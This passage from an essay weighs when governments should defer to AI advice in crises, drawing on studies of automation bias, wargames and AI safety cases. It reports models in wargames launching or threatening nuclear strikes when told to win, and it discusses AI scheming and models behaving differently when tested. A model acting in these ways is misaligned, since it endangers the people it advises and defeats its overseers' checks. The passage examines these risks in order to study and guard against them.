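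Language models complicate the theory because they can recommend actions as well as make predictions. When Jensen and colleagues asked models what to do in a crisis, the models recommended actions although nobody had told them how to value a lost city, so their answers implied some valuation of their own. If models also became good at valuing outcomes, they would begin to replace human judgment as Goldfarb and Lindsay define it, and that judgment might become less valuable.

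On current evidence, the values a model implicitly applies are unstable. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons much less often when it reasoned in Japanese than in English, although the losses at stake were identical. A government that doesn't state its values may therefore get advice based on values that depend on how the prompt is worded. Greater skill also wouldn't give a model the authority to make these decisions. Even if it could accurately predict how many deaths voters would accept to defend an ally, an accountable government should still decide whether to act on that number.

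US Army officers have reached a compatible conclusion by trying models out. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) draws on wargames and the army's experiments with generative AI in planning exercises. In a discussion of the work, Metcalf, Wilcox and Spahr (2026) conclude that AI excels at data and control but can't master the art of command. Their conclusion is an informed impression of the systems available at the time.

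### What people do with AI advice

All this assumes a minister who gives advice the weight it deserves, but people often give it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) adds that this includes relying on the system even when other information contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when there is evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative.

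*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in a national security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

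People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. This is a concern for governments because a minister who has used a chatbot for a few months and attended a briefing may be near the level of knowledge at which people over-rely on AI most.

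Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the algorithm's answer when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the other group. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

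This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and had been better at the task in practice rounds. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for both, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. They also took part three years apart, and ChatGPT became popular in between. Above all, a minister who hears that an enemy is bluffing has nothing to check the advice against that is comparable to the picture the cadets could look at.

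The same paper reports that people rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their aversion to it. Kahn and colleagues count anyone who received correct advice and didn't switch answers as rejecting it, which seems to include people whose first answer was already right. They acknowledge that not switching may reflect confidence in one's first answer as well as distrust.

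They also cite a review of earlier research that found people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Officials who watch the adviser in the worked example succeed in one familiar case after another will have less and less reason to check its work. They may be out of the habit of checking when a novel crisis arrives and its accuracy falls to 60% or 40%.

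One countermeasure is to make people commit to an answer before seeing the system's recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reports that this reduces over-reliance, but that people prefer and trust designs that don't require it. It would also help the minister, who can treat the system's agreement as evidence only if she reached her answer independently. The cadets and the public also answered first, so both groups might have followed wrong advice more often if they had seen it at the start.

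### The same advice, better and worse results

Running a small business, unlike recognizing aircraft, has no single right answer, which makes it closer to the choices that governments face. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half access over WhatsApp to GPT-4, which they had instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser, and then tracked everyone's revenues and profits.

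Otis and colleagues found that an AI assistant had no clear effect on entrepreneurs' business performance on average. But those whose businesses had been performing well did just over 15% better with the assistant, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. If the two groups were equal in size, the average gain would be about 3.5%, which normal variation in small businesses' performance could easily hide.

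*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, concludes that the entrepreneurs' own judgment explained the gap between the stronger and weaker ones. They differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. The study found that the stronger entrepreneurs didn't ask better questions or receive different advice.

If they are right, consulting a model can be harder than it looks, because a user who receives ten plausible ideas still has to choose among them. One who chooses poorly may be worse off than if he had never asked. The experiment is therefore a problem for Lackey's approach, which relies on listeners to evaluate what experts tell them, because the people who most need good advice may be the least able to evaluate it. Deferring to the model, as Zagzebski's approach suggests, wouldn't have helped them either, because a list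 of options contains no single recommendation to defer to.

The result is limited evidence about today's models, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and a better adviser might give struggling owners fewer bad ideas to choose from. The comparison between strong and weak businesses also depended on subgroups, so the difference might come partly from something else, such as having the cash to follow a suggestion through. But governments also differ in how well they select and carry out advice, and a weak cabinet that buys access to the best model available should not expect a strong cabinet's results.

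### What would justify deference?

*Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames* (2025) calls for auditable safety cases for AI systems of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers prepare them for nuclear plants and railways, for example. A safety case is auditable if an outsider can trace each claim to its evidence and check that evidence.

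For the minister's adviser, the main claim might be that officials can safely use this version of the model to generate options in a naval dispute, provided they decide before reading its recommendation. Supporting claims would cover its known failures. For example, the developers would have to show that the recommendation doesn't depend on the order of the options, a test that the models Jensen and colleagues tested often failed. They would also have to show that the model doesn't switch from restraint to nuclear use when the prompt adds a deadline or an order to win, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games.

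A safety case for consulting a model would be much easier to write than one for deferring to it. If the claim is only that the model suggests useful options, testers can show those options to experienced officials. A claim that a minister should follow the model's advice in an unprecedented crisis needs evidence of skill in such crises, and there is hardly any. An honest safety case would include this gap, which would be useful for the minister to know. The danger is that a safety case will look complete because every section has been filled in. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* notes that standard notations exist for such arguments, but that none of them settles whether the contents describe a decision or just make it look better.

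In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider a far more extreme kind of reliance, in which AI systems do almost all the work of developing their successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Stastny call this deference, though it is closer to what the minister would call delegation. They expect competition to push people towards it, because the systems would work so much faster than people that checking everything would take too long.

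Greenblatt and Stastny set two main requirements for the AI systems. First, the systems must not be scheming, which means pretending to share people's aims while secretly working against them. Second, they must be aligned and effective on tasks whose results people can't easily check. This includes having good judgment in fields with poor or no feedback, a description that almost fits a novel crisis. Greenblatt and Stastny also want the systems to remain correctable by some group of people, who would keep control of long-run decisions about values.

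Greenblatt and Stastny don't require the first such systems to be perfect. They hope that good enough systems would make their successors better aligned and wiser, so that each generation deserved more trust than the last. They are fairly confident that something like this is possible but unsure how hard it is to achieve. If the starting point is good, they put the chance that the systems then manage the risks at perhaps more than 90%, even with only about a month's lead over outside threats. No comparable transition has ever happened, so this estimate, like Kennedy's estimate of the chance of war, has no track record behind it.

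For the most part, they set aside the possibility that a system behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. They say so openly, and this lets them concentrate on other difficulties, but a defence ministry couldn't make the same assumption. If models do judge war differently when tested, the ministry would have to deal with that before relying on any of its other tests.

For a minister, the most useful part of Greenblatt and Stastny's proposal is partial deference, in which people defer to AI on some tasks and keep others for themselves. They give strategic choices as an example of what humans might keep until they have reason to trust later systems with them. A foreign ministry might defer to a model on translation and counting ships in photographs, weigh its forecasts of the other side's next move, and consult it about whether to risk a war but keep that decision for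 itself. The ministry could then trust the model with more tasks as evidence accumulated for each, without having to decide whether the model has good judgment in general.

### The cost of refusing good advice

Caution about AI advice can also kill people. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment. Considering only accidents caused by trusting machines therefore gives the wrong idea of how much to trust them.

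People also tend to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. A minister who caused a disaster by following a model's advice would face an inquiry, whereas one who ignored a correct warning might be able to call it an honest mistake. Officials therefore have a personal reason to defer too little, despite a psychological tendency to defer too much. Which influence is stronger probably depends on who will later review their decisions.

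Keay argues that refusing to use AI for analysis would itself be risky, because leaders would draw on a narrower range of evidence for decisions in which mistakes are catastrophic. He wants them to use it to explore many ways a war might unfold, but insists that human judgment remain central. Hill and Gerras (2026) go further and ask whether an AI designed to minimize the risk to human life might make more compassionate decisions about nuclear weapons than a leader assisted by AI. Payne's and Touchent's experiments give little support for trusting current models with such decisions, since an order to win was often enough to make the models threaten or launch nuclear strikes. But the experiments didn't include human leaders under the same orders.

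The lack of a human comparison is the best argument against always refusing to defer. The minister in the example is right 55% of the time and her adviser 60%, so refusing to defer would lead to about fifty more mistakes over a thousand such decisions. She hasn't been tested in a novel crisis either, and Tetlock's results suggest that long experience wouldn't make her much better at forecasting one.

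The minister and the model would each have to answer about 800 comparable questions before a five-point advantage could be clearly distinguished from luck. A ministry can collect that many forecasts about elections, ceasefires and shipping within a few years, and if the model does better, officials should usually follow it on such questions. But a ministry will never see 800 unprecedented crises, so in those cases the minister has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the model's first few forecasts and whether its advice stays the same when the question is reworded. The minister may need much less of that evidence to justify turning back a ship than to justify sinking one.
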